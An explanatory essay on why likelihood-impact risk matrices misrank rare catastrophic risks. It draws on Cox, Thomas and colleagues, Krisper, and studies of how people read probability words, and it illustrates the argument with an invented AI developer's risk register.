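# Limits of risk heat maps and likelihood-impact matrices for catastrophic risks

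## How a likelihood-impact matrix works

A likelihood-impact matrix (also called a risk matrix or heat map) is a grid for ranking risks. One axis lists categories of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and the other lists categories of impact, from negligible to catastrophic. An assessor picks one category on each axis for each risk, and the colour or score of the cell where they meet sets the risk's priority. Companies use the grid to choose which risks the board should discuss, armed forces use it to decide who must approve a hazard, and governments use it to compare national emergencies. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) say in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that the grid is attractive because a reader can see at a glance how serious a hazard is, how it compares with others, and how far a protective measure would move it.

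### From two ratings to a decision

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes the usual procedure. Subject-matter experts go through a list of projects, threats or hazards and assign each one a probability category and an impact category, which together identify a cell in the matrix. The organization has already given each row and column a number, and a formula combines the two numbers into a score for the cell, usually by multiplying them. Some matrices use other formulas, but the score never falls when either rating rises. The last step is to colour the cells, from green in the low-low corner, through yellow and orange, to red in the high-high corner.

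One of Wall's examples is a US Army matrix in which likelihood runs from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall writes the formula as a product of the weighted ratings, but the scores in the grid are weighted sums, so an almost certain catastrophe scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. He found no stated reason for the numbering or the weights. A catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8 and is yellow, one level below a "likely" event with "serious" consequences, which scores 3.0 and is orange.

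Somebody had to choose yellow for the first of those cells and orange for the second, because the two axes don't determine the colours. Wall starts from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what is the outcome if it does? He adds a fourth, about how the decision maker feels about the likely outcomes, and argues that colours are meaningless unless the decision maker chose them. That is a little strong, since an analyst can apply preferences that a board has already stated. But the border between amber and red is a policy choice, and readers of the finished chart rarely see who made it.

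The risk level that a matrix assigns to a hazard can determine who must approve the risk. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military programmes and their contractors, has four severity categories and five probability levels, plus a sixth level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. The "catastrophic" category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. Each hazard gets a code, such as 1A for catastrophic and frequent, and the matrix assigns each code a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Before anyone exposes people or equipment to the hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk. If the level is Serious or High, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. A catastrophic hazard at the "improbable" level is only Medium, so people or equipment can be exposed to it without the user representative's agreement.

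### Origins in weapons safety

The matrix developed over earlier editions of this same standard, MIL-STD-882. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides by McAllister and Turner, engineers at the Air Force and Raytheon, traces its history. The first edition, in 1969, defined levels of hazard and had no matrix. The second, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), added levels of probability, from "frequent" to "impossible". It still had no matrix, but it gave an example of how to rank hazards by assigning numbers to the severity category and the probability level and combining them mathematically. Early in a design, severity alone was generally enough, because engineers could still remove the hazard altogether. They considered probability for the hazards that remained.

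Matrices appeared in an appendix in 1984, and the 1993 edition attached example probabilities to the rows. The lowest row was anything below one in a million. The row above it ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, a span of three orders of magnitude, while the middle rows each covered one. McAllister and Turner report that a committee chose these figures and that there were too few rows for each to cover a factor of ten. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed out of reach. The 2000 edition did not use multiplication and instead numbered its twenty cells from 1 (worst) to 20, with an improbable catastrophe at 12.

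These first users were assessing the hazards of a single aircraft or missile. When they needed a probability, the 1977 text referred them to safety records from similar systems, which existed for many of the hazards. The text's worst category was death or the loss of the system, and the losses they had in mind had an upper limit.

### The company's risk register

A business usually bases its matrix on a risk register, a list of risks with their ratings and planned responses. Curtis and Carey (2012), in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, describe how a company fills one in. COSO, a committee of US accounting and auditing associations that publishes guidance on risk management, commissioned the paper from the consultancy Deloitte. Staff first draw up a broad list of things that could go wrong. They agree on common scales, rate each risk, consider how risks might interact, and compare the results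 with the levels of risk that the company will tolerate. Management then decides whether to accept, reduce, share or avoid each risk.

The sample scales in the paper run from 1 to 5. Curtis and Carey warn that a ten-point scale would have assessors arguing over the difference between a six and a seven. The impact scale covers financial loss, injuries, press coverage, trouble with regulators and the departure of managers, and a risk takes the highest rating it earns on any of them. The top impact band has no upper limit, since it includes any financial loss of a set amount "or more". The lowest likelihood band, "rare", means once in 100 years or less, with no lower limit above zero. Catastrophes belong in these two open-ended bands.

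A rating also depends on which safeguards the assessor assumes. Inherent risk is the risk before management acts on it, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Curtis and Carey acknowledge that companies interpret these terms differently. Some define inherent risk as the risk if current controls fail, and others as the risk if current controls work but nobody adds new ones. Two departments can therefore rate the same risk differently even when they agree on the facts.

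Large organizations combine separate risk registers into one for the whole enterprise. Under guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, cybersecurity teams record the likelihood and impact of threat events in their own register, which feeds into the enterprise one. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) covers the estimates, and its *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) covers the priorities and responses recorded alongside them. Directors see the results of this process. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a newer COSO paper that draws on a survey and interviews with risk managers, opens with a fictional board member half an hour before a meeting. Her packet holds a heat map, a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph on risk appetite (how much risk the company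 is willing to take), and she cannot tell from any of it what the company wants her to do.

### What the numbers mean

Matrices differ in how they define their categories. A qualitative matrix uses only words, such as "unlikely" and "major". A quantitative matrix has numerical ranges on both axes and well-measured risks to put in them. Most matrices in practical use fall between the two and are usually called semi-quantitative, though Sutherland and colleagues call them "semiqualitative". Their example is the United Kingdom's National Risk Register. It has five likelihood bands with stated probabilities, from under 1 in 500 to over 125 in 500, and each band represents a likelihood about five times that of the band before. Its impact ratings rank impacts without showing how much larger one is than another.

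Putting numbers on word categories does not make a matrix quantitative. In *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, the FAIR Institute, which promotes measuring cyber risk in money, asked NIST not to present semi-quantitative methods as a form of quantitative ones. The institute has its own method to promote, but the point is sound because the numbers in a matrix are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. A 4 is more than a 2, but not twice as much. Places in a race are also ordinal, and multiplying a runner's places in two races does not give a time. A risk score is the product of two ordinal numbers and has no unit.

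The quantities that a score stands in for have units. Wall gives the example of a government that wants to know how much earthquakes will cost it over twenty years if it does nothing. Geologists estimate how often earthquakes occur and how their sizes vary, and engineers and insurers estimate the damage that each size causes. A computer then simulates the twenty years many times and counts how often each total cost occurs. The result approximates a loss distribution, which gives every possible loss and its probability. Expected loss is the average of that distribution, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The tail of the distribution contains the rare, very large losses, and tail risk is the risk of such a loss.

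A matrix records one point from each risk's distribution of possible outcomes, and the instructions to the assessor determine which one. The UK register uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and Curtis and Carey ask for the highest anticipated consequence. Either way, the matrix omits the rest of the distribution, including anything worse than the recorded scenario.

### The register of an invented AI developer

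To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a company that develops advanced AI models rates its risks on the scales below. All the numbers are invented.

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | under $1 million |
| 2 | 1–5% | $1–10 million |
| 3 | 5–20% | $10–100 million |
| 4 | 20–50% | $100 million–1 billion |
| 5 | over 50% | over $1 billion |

The score is the likelihood rating times the impact rating. Scores of 1 to 4 are green, 5 to 12 amber, and 15 to 25 red (no two ratings multiply to 13 or 14). Of the 25 cells, eight are green, eleven amber and six red. The company has four risks on its register:

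| Risk | Probability in a year | Loss | Ratings | Score | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service outage | 60% | $5 million | 5 × 2 | 10 | amber | $3 million |
| B. Data breach | 15% | $60 million | 3 × 3 | 9 | amber | $9 million |
| C. Copyright settlement | 30% | $300 million | 4 × 4 | 16 | red | $90 million |
| D. Catastrophic misuse of a model | 0.5% | $500 billion | 1 × 5 | 5 | amber | $2.5 billion |

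The example is greatly simplified. It assumes that each risk happens at most once a year and always causes the same loss, so the expected loss is the probability times the loss. It also assigns a dollar value to the deaths in Risk D. At an assumed $10 million per life, 50,000 deaths come to $500 billion, though many people would reject both that figure and the practice of valuing lives in dollars. Most of that loss would fall on people outside the company, which could never pay it. The example uses a dollar figure for Risk D only so that all four risks can be listed in one column.

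The matrix correctly ranks the copyright settlement above the outage and the breach, since the settlement has by far the largest expected loss of the three. It makes a small mistake in ranking the outage above the breach, which has three times the expected loss. Its larger mistake is giving risk D the lowest score of the four, although D's expected loss is about 28 times that of risk C and 96% of the register's total. A board that discussed only the red cells would discuss the copyright settlement and overlook risk D.

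A larger loss would not raise risk D's score either. Its impact rating is already 5, the maximum, so a loss of $5 trillion would get the same score as a loss of $500 billion. A risk with a likelihood rating of 1 can score at most 5, and red begins at 15. Risk D's score would still be 5 if its probability fell to one in a million or rose to 0.9%.

In 99.5% of years, risk D does not happen, and the company loses at most $365 million even if the other three risks all occur. In the remaining 0.5%, it loses at least $500 billion. The average is about $2.6 billion a year, an amount the company would not lose in any actual year. Expected loss can therefore also be misleading for a risk like D, and its use as a measure of harm from which nobody recovers is disputed.

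An engineer who puts a common fault in the wrong cell will probably find out, because the fault will recur and the records will show how often. The damage in the meantime is bounded. For risk D, there may be no record against which to check the 0.5% estimate, the first occurrence may be catastrophic, and the top impact band has no upper limit. A tool that suits frequent, bounded losses may therefore fail for rare, unbounded ones. The problem could be the choice of bands, which the company could easily redraw, or the practice of giving each risk two ratings and a place on a grid.

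## How the grid merges and misranks risks

A company can fix some of a matrix's mistakes by moving the edges of its bands or recolouring a cell, but others occur in any grid. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, tells the two apart by measuring each risk as its probability times its loss and checking whether the colours rank risks in the same order. This test is lenient on the matrix because it leaves out errors by the people who choose the ratings.

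### Which colourings are consistent

Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. The invented AI developer's matrix fails even this. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million is rated 1 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so it scores 4 and is green, with an expected loss of $8.1 million. A 55% chance of losing $11 million is rated 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so it scores 15 and is red, with an expected loss of about $6 million. The company could fix this particular fault by colouring the first risk's cell amber.

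Other faults cannot be fixed this way. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proofs. Combinations of probability and loss that give the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve, since a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so if a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would cut both cells, with part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks would then have a larger expected loss than some red ones. A weakly consistent matrix therefore cannot have red and green cells side by side.

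The matrix also cannot have a red cell in the bottom row, where the least likely risks go. That row starts at a probability of zero, so each of its cells includes risks of almost no size, however bad the loss would be. A red cell there would include risks smaller than some green ones. For the same reason, the column for the mildest losses cannot have a red cell. The matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

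Cox adds two more conditions. Betweenness means that a risk whose probability and loss both rise gradually must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. Consistent colouring means that risks of equal size should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the curves that connect equal risks cut across its rectangular cells, so Cox requires it only of red and green. A cell gets an intermediate colour if it contains both risks as large as some in red cells and risks as small as some in green cells.

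The three conditions together require every cell in the bottom row and left-hand column to be green, and allow no red cells in the next row or column. A three-colour 3×3 matrix then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red.

The rules give rare catastrophes the same colour as trivial risks, which is awkward for anyone who wants a matrix to draw attention to the catastrophes. The theorem uses scales that run from 0 to 1, so it assumes a worst possible loss. But the developer's top impact band has no upper limit, and the cell that contains risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, can include risks larger than many red ones. The same cell also includes a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $2 billion, which has an expected loss of $2. Colouring the cell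 red would break weak consistency, and colouring it green would be absurd because it contains D, so the only option left is amber, which gives the board very little information.

The argument about the bottom row still applies if a board gives catastrophes more weight than their expected loss implies, provided that its concern about any given loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of that loss does. The board could avoid this conclusion by rating every catastrophe red, however improbable, but it would then have to give a meteorite hitting the data centre the same priority as far more likely catastrophes.

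### How many pairs a matrix can rank

According to Cox, typical matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The remaining comparisons can be ambiguous rather than wrong, so the result does not mean that matrices get nine comparisons in ten wrong. It also depends on how the hazards are randomly selected. Eight to Late's account assumes that each hazard's probability and impact are independent of each other and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

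A 2×2 grid with both axes cut at 0.5 has one low cell, one high cell and two medium cells. Under the same assumption, two random hazards get the same rating 37.5% of the time, so the grid cannot rank them. The ratings put the hazards in the right order in about 58% of pairs and in the wrong order in about 5%. But even when the order is right, the comparison is ambiguous to someone who sees only the ratings, unless one hazard is high and the other is low. That happens in 12.5% of pairs, compared with about 12% for the 3×3 colouring that Cox's rules allow and 22% for the 4×4 one.

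The low figure therefore mostly reflects what a reader can be certain of. A matrix does much better than guessing when hazards are spread evenly over the grid, but the risks in real registers rarely are, and they can differ in size by far more than their ratings suggest.

### Range compression and misranking

Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. A 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion falls in the same cell as risk D, but its expected loss is $10 million, 1/250 of D's. The open-ended top band accounts for much of this difference, but closed bands compress risks too. The middle cell of the developer's matrix, for a 5–20% chance of losing $10–100 million, covers expected losses from $0.5 million to $20 million, a factor of 40.

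Bands cause the opposite distortion at their edges, where a small change in an estimate has a large effect on the score. If the probability of risk D rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, its likelihood rating would go from 1 to 2 and its score would double to 10, the same as the service outage's. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, includes this among 24 problems collected from each stage of a risk assessment. Some of them, such as overlooking an important factor or waiting years to learn whether an estimate was right, also affect quantitative methods, as he acknowledges, but the compression and the jumps at the edges come from the bands.

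A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when every rating is correct, which Krisper calls risk inversion. In his example, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1. Multiplying the ratings gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper gives the car's annual total as about 100 litres, so the inversion is worse than he reports.

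Matrices can also overrate severe events. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US military standard, the smaller leak would arguably be a medium risk and the larger one a high risk. But the smaller leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A board therefore can't correct for misranking by moving every severe risk up a level.

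### When the severe risks are the rare ones

The matrix does worst when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely risks tend to be less severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates an example from Cox in which severity always equals 0.75 minus probability and a 2×2 grid divides both scales at 0.5.

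No risk on this line can be high, because a probability and a severity above 0.5 would add up to more than 0.75. A risk is low when its probability and severity are both between 0.25 and 0.5. The product of the two is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at either end of that range and 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.141, in the middle. All the other risks are medium, and their products are below 0.125. For example, a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 give a product of 0.035. Every low risk is therefore larger than every medium one, so the matrix misorders every pair of risks that it rates differently, while ordering them by coin toss would be right half the time.

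This result depends on where the line relating severity to probability falls relative to the cuts, not just on negative correlation. If severity equals 1.25 minus probability, the correlation is just as strong, but the high cell contains the risks with the largest products of probability and severity, and the matrix correctly ranks every high risk above every medium one. The people who draw the grid rarely know where the line is, so they cannot tell which case applies.

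Registers that include catastrophes tend to have this negative correlation between likelihood and loss. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management helps to create it, because organizations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. An activity that often caused catastrophes would also be unlikely to continue for long. In the developer's register, the most likely risk has the smallest loss and the least likely has the largest. The rank correlation is −0.8, on a scale where −1 means that one order exactly reverses the other.

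Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian estimates of their frequency from 1987 to 1996 and severity ratings based on criteria from the UK's National Health Service. The frequencies spanned about six orders of magnitude, and their rank correlation with severity was −0.81. The matrix clearly compressed the range of risks, since its green cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But it separated the low and medium risks correctly. The researchers produced a misranking only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four additional points, two of which were rated medium despite being smaller than a risk in a green cell.

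The researchers concluded that the problem is real but was limited in this case. The test was mild. It covered twelve hazards, with severities they had assigned in round powers of ten, and none of the infections reached the two highest risk levels. It does show that a negative correlation is a reason to check a matrix against the available figures, rather than proof that its ranking is backwards.

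### Scores that depend on the numbering

In Cox's example, the 2×2 grid overrates the rare, severe risks. The developer's matrix underrates risk D because the largest of the four losses is 100,000 times the smallest, while their impact ratings run only from 2 to 5. The ranking also depends on the numbers the company assigned to the bands.

It could also have numbered them with 1 as the worst rating, so that the lowest score had the highest priority. The outage and the copyright settlement would then tie for first place, followed by D and then the data breach. Or it could have started at 0, one of several numberings that Krisper lists. D would then have a likelihood rating of 0, so its score would be 0 whatever its impact rating. The table gives the scores under each system, with the rank in brackets. The last column of scores shows the results of a repair discussed below.

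| Risk | 1 to 5, multiplied | 5 to 1, multiplied (lowest is worst) | 0 to 4, multiplied | Tenfold bands, exponents added | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service outage | 10 (2nd) | 4 (tied 1st) | 4 (tied 2nd) | 5 (4th) | $3 million |
| B. Data breach | 9 (3rd) | 9 (4th) | 4 (tied 2nd) | 6 (3rd) | $9 million |
| C. Copyright settlement | 16 (1st) | 4 (tied 1st) | 9 (1st) | 7 (2nd) | $90 million |
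| D. Catastrophic misuse | 5 (4th) | 5 (3rd) | 0 (4th) | 8 (1st) | $2.5 billion |

Risks B and D show why the direction of the scales matters. B's original ratings are 3 and 3, and D's are 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6, but the balanced pair has the larger product, 9 against 5. Reversing the scales leaves both products unchanged and changes only whether a high or a low product is worse, so B and D swap places in the ranking.

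Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, found the same reversal in a drilling example from a trade magazine. The example has three possible outcomes: severe loss of drilling fluid (a 40% chance of losing $1–5 million), trouble controlling the well (10%, $5–20 million) and a blowout (5%, over $20 million). Fluid loss ranks first and the blowout last when high scores mark the worst risks, but the blowout ranks first when low scores do.

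*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* examined how common such problems were by searching a database of oil and gas papers, which returned 527 results. It excluded the 120 papers from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30 papers. Five of these used low scores for the worst risks, and the rest used high scores. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight had a layout similar to one in which a blowout in a yellow cell had a larger expected loss than any risk in the red cells. The sample may not represent the industry because it included only papers that promoted matrices, and the review covered how people designed the matrices but not what happened to the wells.

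The positions of the boundaries between bands also affected the ranking. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest band fixed, made the limits of the other bands grow by a constant multiplier, and varied the multiplier for one axis at a time. When low scores were the worst, the blowout ranked last with a cost multiplier of 3.0, second with 3.2 and first with 3.4, although nothing about the well had changed. When high scores were the worst, changing the cost bands did not affect the order, but the blowout always ranked last, even though its expected loss was about twice that of either alternative by the paper's midpoint figures.

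They also calculated a "lie factor", which the statistician Edward Tufte and a co-author devised to measure how misleading a chart is. It is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score. Between the third and fourth cost bands of the drilling matrix, the midpoint rises from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises from 3 to 4, an increase of 33%. This gives a lie factor of 11.4, compared with 1 for an accurate chart. Nine of the 30 papers gave enough figures for the calculation, and their average lie factors ranged from 1 to 745 for consequence and from 3 to 5,935 for probability.

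A scale can have a high lie factor and still be useful. The earthquake magnitude scale would have a very high one because each step represents a multiple of the step before, yet seismologists use it without trouble. The distortion causes errors when people multiply the scores as though they were amounts, as they do with most matrices.

### Logarithmic scales

Scores can follow expected loss closely if each band covers ten times as much as the one before. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposes such logarithmic axes so that a matrix can distinguish hazards of enormously different sizes. The examples in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* include tenfold bands for likelihood (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year) and severity (1 to 10 deaths, with injuries weighted to count towards the total).

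Scores on these axes should be added, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss). In the developer's register, each band's rating can be the exponent of its lower edge. A probability of 10–100% gets −1, since 10% is 10⁻¹, and a probability of 0.1–1% gets −3. A loss of $1–10 million gets 6, and a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion gets 11. Risk D then scores 11 − 3 = 8, ahead of C with 7, B with 6 and A with 5, which matches the order of their expected losses. The 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion, which used to share D's cell, scores only 6.

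The remaining errors are limited in size. Two risks with the same score can still differ by a factor of up to 100, because each cell covers a factor of ten in both directions. Risks whose scores are one apart can be in the wrong order by a factor of up to ten, but those two or more apart are always in the right order. The direction of the numbering no longer matters, since reversing both scales only reverses the ranking. This is at least one exception to the claim by Thomas and colleagues that the problems they found are inherent in the structure of matrices and cannot be overcome.

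Adding the developer's original ratings gives totals of 7, 6, 8 and 6, which leaves D tied for last place. D came first only once there were separate impact bands for losses above $1 billion.

A logarithmic scale still leaves a problem in the bottom row. The scale never reaches zero, so the company has to stop somewhere and put everything rarer into a final band with no lower limit. Cox's argument against a red cell applies again to that band. Grouping scores by colour can also undo what the logarithmic scale gained. Vatanpour and colleagues used logarithmic scales, but their green cells still covered a factor of 1,000. Levine claims only that logarithmic axes relieve some of the matrix's limitations. Vatanpour and colleagues quote him as saying that matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" when frequency and consequence are negatively correlated.

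A company that can place a risk in the right tenfold bands already has rough figures for its probability and loss, so it could multiply them without a grid. The bands may still help a group that can agree on "between 0.1% and 1%" but not on 0.5%. They help less when the loss is uncertain. If misuse of a model could cost anything from $10 million to $500 billion, no single column is correct, and Cox argues that nobody can categorize the severity of such a risk objectively.

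The company could not decide where to spend its money from a ranking of risks alone, even a correct one. Suppose one safeguard halves the probability of risk D to 0.25%, and another reduces the probability of an outage from 60% to 45%. The first lowers expected loss by $1.25 billion a year, but D stays in the same cell on both the original and the logarithmic grid. The second lowers it by only $750,000 a year, but reduces the outage's score on the original grid from 10 to 8. A manager whose targets depended on that score would choose the second. Neither grid includes the cost of the safeguards, which is one reason to accept Cox's conclusion that companies cannot allocate resources effectively based on risk categories.

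### Caution or abolition

Cox still accepts the use of matrices, provided that people use them with caution and carefully explain the judgements built into them. He also notes that little research has rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly think that filling in a matrix can start a useful discussion, so long as its output informs the decision rather than replacing it.

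Thomas and colleagues go further and oppose using matrices for any important decision. They reject the demand that critics first supply an alternative, arguing that doctors could see bloodletting was a bad treatment without having a new one. The Society of Petroleum Engineers, which had published most of the papers they criticized, ran a summary of their work, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), in its magazine JPT. Krisper also recommends avoiding matrices altogether, though his research group is developing its own quantitative tool.

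Cox's caution fits the evidence better for ordinary hazards. A matrix with consistent colours can separate large risks from small ones, and tenfold bands remove much of the arbitrariness that Thomas and colleagues found. For a rare catastrophe, the explanation Cox asks for would be uncomfortable to give a board, because the developer would have to say that the amber cell containing risk D covers risks from a few dollars a year to billions, and that recolouring the cell would not help.

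## How people fill in and read a matrix

Cox's test assumes that every risk is already in the right cell. In practice, someone at the company has to turn a belief about the risk into a word such as "rare" and match that word to a row. The finished chart then goes to directors who did not hear the discussion. Mistakes at any of these steps add to the errors of the grid itself. Psychologists know a good deal about how people use such words, but few have run experiments on matrices.

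### From a belief to a word

Many matrices label their likelihood rows with words, which people interpret in their own ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has the same problem with its reports. The guidelines for its 2007 report defined "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood the words as defined.

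They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the report and moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors meant, then marked the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and another could also consult the panel's table of definitions at any time. The rest read sentences with a range of percentages next to each term.

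Among volunteers whose sentences did not include percentages, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the panel's upper limit for "very unlikely". Estimates for "very likely" were much closer to the panel's definition, with a median of 86%. The table of definitions made almost no difference at the low end. Of the people who had it, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that was wholly above 10%, compared with 51% of those who did not.

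Putting percentages inside the sentence helped. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions fell from 53% to 41% across the terms. But a median of 17% means that at least half of these readers gave a figure above the 10% limit, even with the correct range in front of them.

The wording of the sentences may be partly responsible. The researchers reworded four sentences to balance the terms, and one then read that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. Anyone who misread the double negative would have moved the slider the wrong way. But the answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term, so awkward wording was probably not the main cause.

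A larger experiment with clearer definitions got better results, but with the same weakness at the low end. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people, just over half of them in Australia, statements from US intelligence reports. The US intelligence community's standard gives each term a separate range, with "very unlikely" meaning 5–20%. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover between them, an overlap of 53%.

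The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets after each term. It was about 40% for those who had to click a link or hover over the word to see the range. Only about half of them did, and even those who looked averaged 44% with the link and 49% with hovering. A company that defines its likelihood bands in a separate risk manual should expect similar results.

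People also disagreed more about the low terms than the high ones. The standard deviation of the best estimates was 21 percentage points for "very unlikely" and 13 for "very likely". An error of the same number of points also changes the expected loss by a far larger proportion when the probability is low. Reading a 90% probability as 77% lowers the expected loss by a seventh, but reading a 0.5% probability as 10% multiplies it by twenty.

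An error of that size is quite possible in the lowest row of a matrix. A 2021 review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies in which people put numbers on words for probability. They took "rare" to mean 10% on average, with wide variation. In Curtis and Carey's sample scale for companies, "rare" means once in 100 years or less often.

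If the invented AI developer names its lowest likelihood row "rare", a director who takes the word to mean 10% will think that risk D, the catastrophic misuse of a model, has an expected loss of $50 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion. An employee who interprets "rare" the same way might put a 10% risk in this row, which is intended for risks under 1%. The row already has no lower limit above zero, and such mistakes would make its upper limit unreliable too. The employee's mistake is an inference, because the volunteers in these experiments interpreted other people's words and did not choose words for their own beliefs.

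The company might never notice, because everyone in the meeting would agree that the risk is rare. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that others understand the words as they do. They add that readers may disagree about the event as well as its probability. One of their sentences concerned a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, and people can differ over what counts as large or abrupt. "Catastrophic misuse" is similarly ambiguous. Two directors could both accept 0.5% while one imagines a thousand deaths and the other a million.

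Words for low probabilities can also push people's estimates the other way, towards zero. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) describes research in which people mostly associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with things that do not happen. For example, they tended to take an "improbable" exam grade to mean one that nobody had received, rather than one that a few students had. In a later experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, people who saw "unlikely", or "unlikely" followed by "20% chance", tended to give outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one.

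People therefore seem to give "very unlikely" too high a probability when asked for a number, but think of something that never happens when asked for an example. The second habit may matter more to a board, because directors looking at a heat map are rarely asked for a number. It is also more dangerous for risk D, since a director who takes "rare" to mean "won't happen" will not discuss the risk at all. Putting the percentage before the word is an easy precaution, although the experiment tested it at 20%, not at the far lower probabilities of catastrophes.

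Organizations often resist such numbers because they look more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe how Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit print numbers from 0/10 to 10/10 beside its probability words between 2004 and 2011. His staff objected at first that readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to the practice and became more attentive to their judgements. A scale in tenths would be useless for risk D, since 0.5% rounds to 0/10. Wintle and colleagues suggest that institutions dealing with rare events reserve some words for narrow ranges such as 0–5% or even 0–1%, but add that people may struggle to tell more than seven terms apart.

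### From a word to a cell

Choosing a cell also introduces errors. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's judgements of probability and value differ systematically from the objective figures. Using this work, Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, worked out how such biases would shift risks on a matrix, then looked for those shifts in matrices from industry. They found that likelihood ratings shifted towards the centre of the scale and impact ratings were too high.

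The table shows how this could change the developer's register if, for illustration, each likelihood rating moved one step towards the middle and each impact rating moved up one step, where possible.

| Risk | Correct ratings | Correct score | Ratings after the drift | Score after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service outage | 5 × 2 | 10 | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| B. Data breach | 3 × 3 | 9 | 3 × 4 | 12 |
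| C. Copyright settlement | 4 × 4 | 16 | 3 × 5 | 15 |
| D. Catastrophic misuse | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2 × 5 | 10 |

The drift narrows the range of scores from 5–16 to 10–15, so the matrix separates the four risks even less than it did before. Risk D still ranks last. Its score doubles, because a likelihood rating of 1 can only drift upwards, but the other three risks gain a step of impact that D cannot gain. A board worried about catastrophes might welcome the error in D's likelihood, but the same drift would quadruple the score of a trivial risk, from 1 to 4.

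Ratings can cluster in the middle of the scale even when raters are unbiased, because companies may leave negligible risks off their registers and fix the most frequent problems before anyone rates them. But the word experiments strengthen the case for bias. Readers in those experiments also erred toward the middle, giving "very unlikely" too high a probability and "very likely" a slightly too low one.

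Neither kind of study measures how often two colleagues would choose the same cell for the same risk, but the spread in the word experiments gives some reason to doubt that they would. The standard deviation for "very unlikely" is 21 percentage points, which is wider than the developer's three lowest likelihood bands combined (they end at 20%). Two people who agree that a risk is "very unlikely" could easily choose different rows once they look at the percentages.

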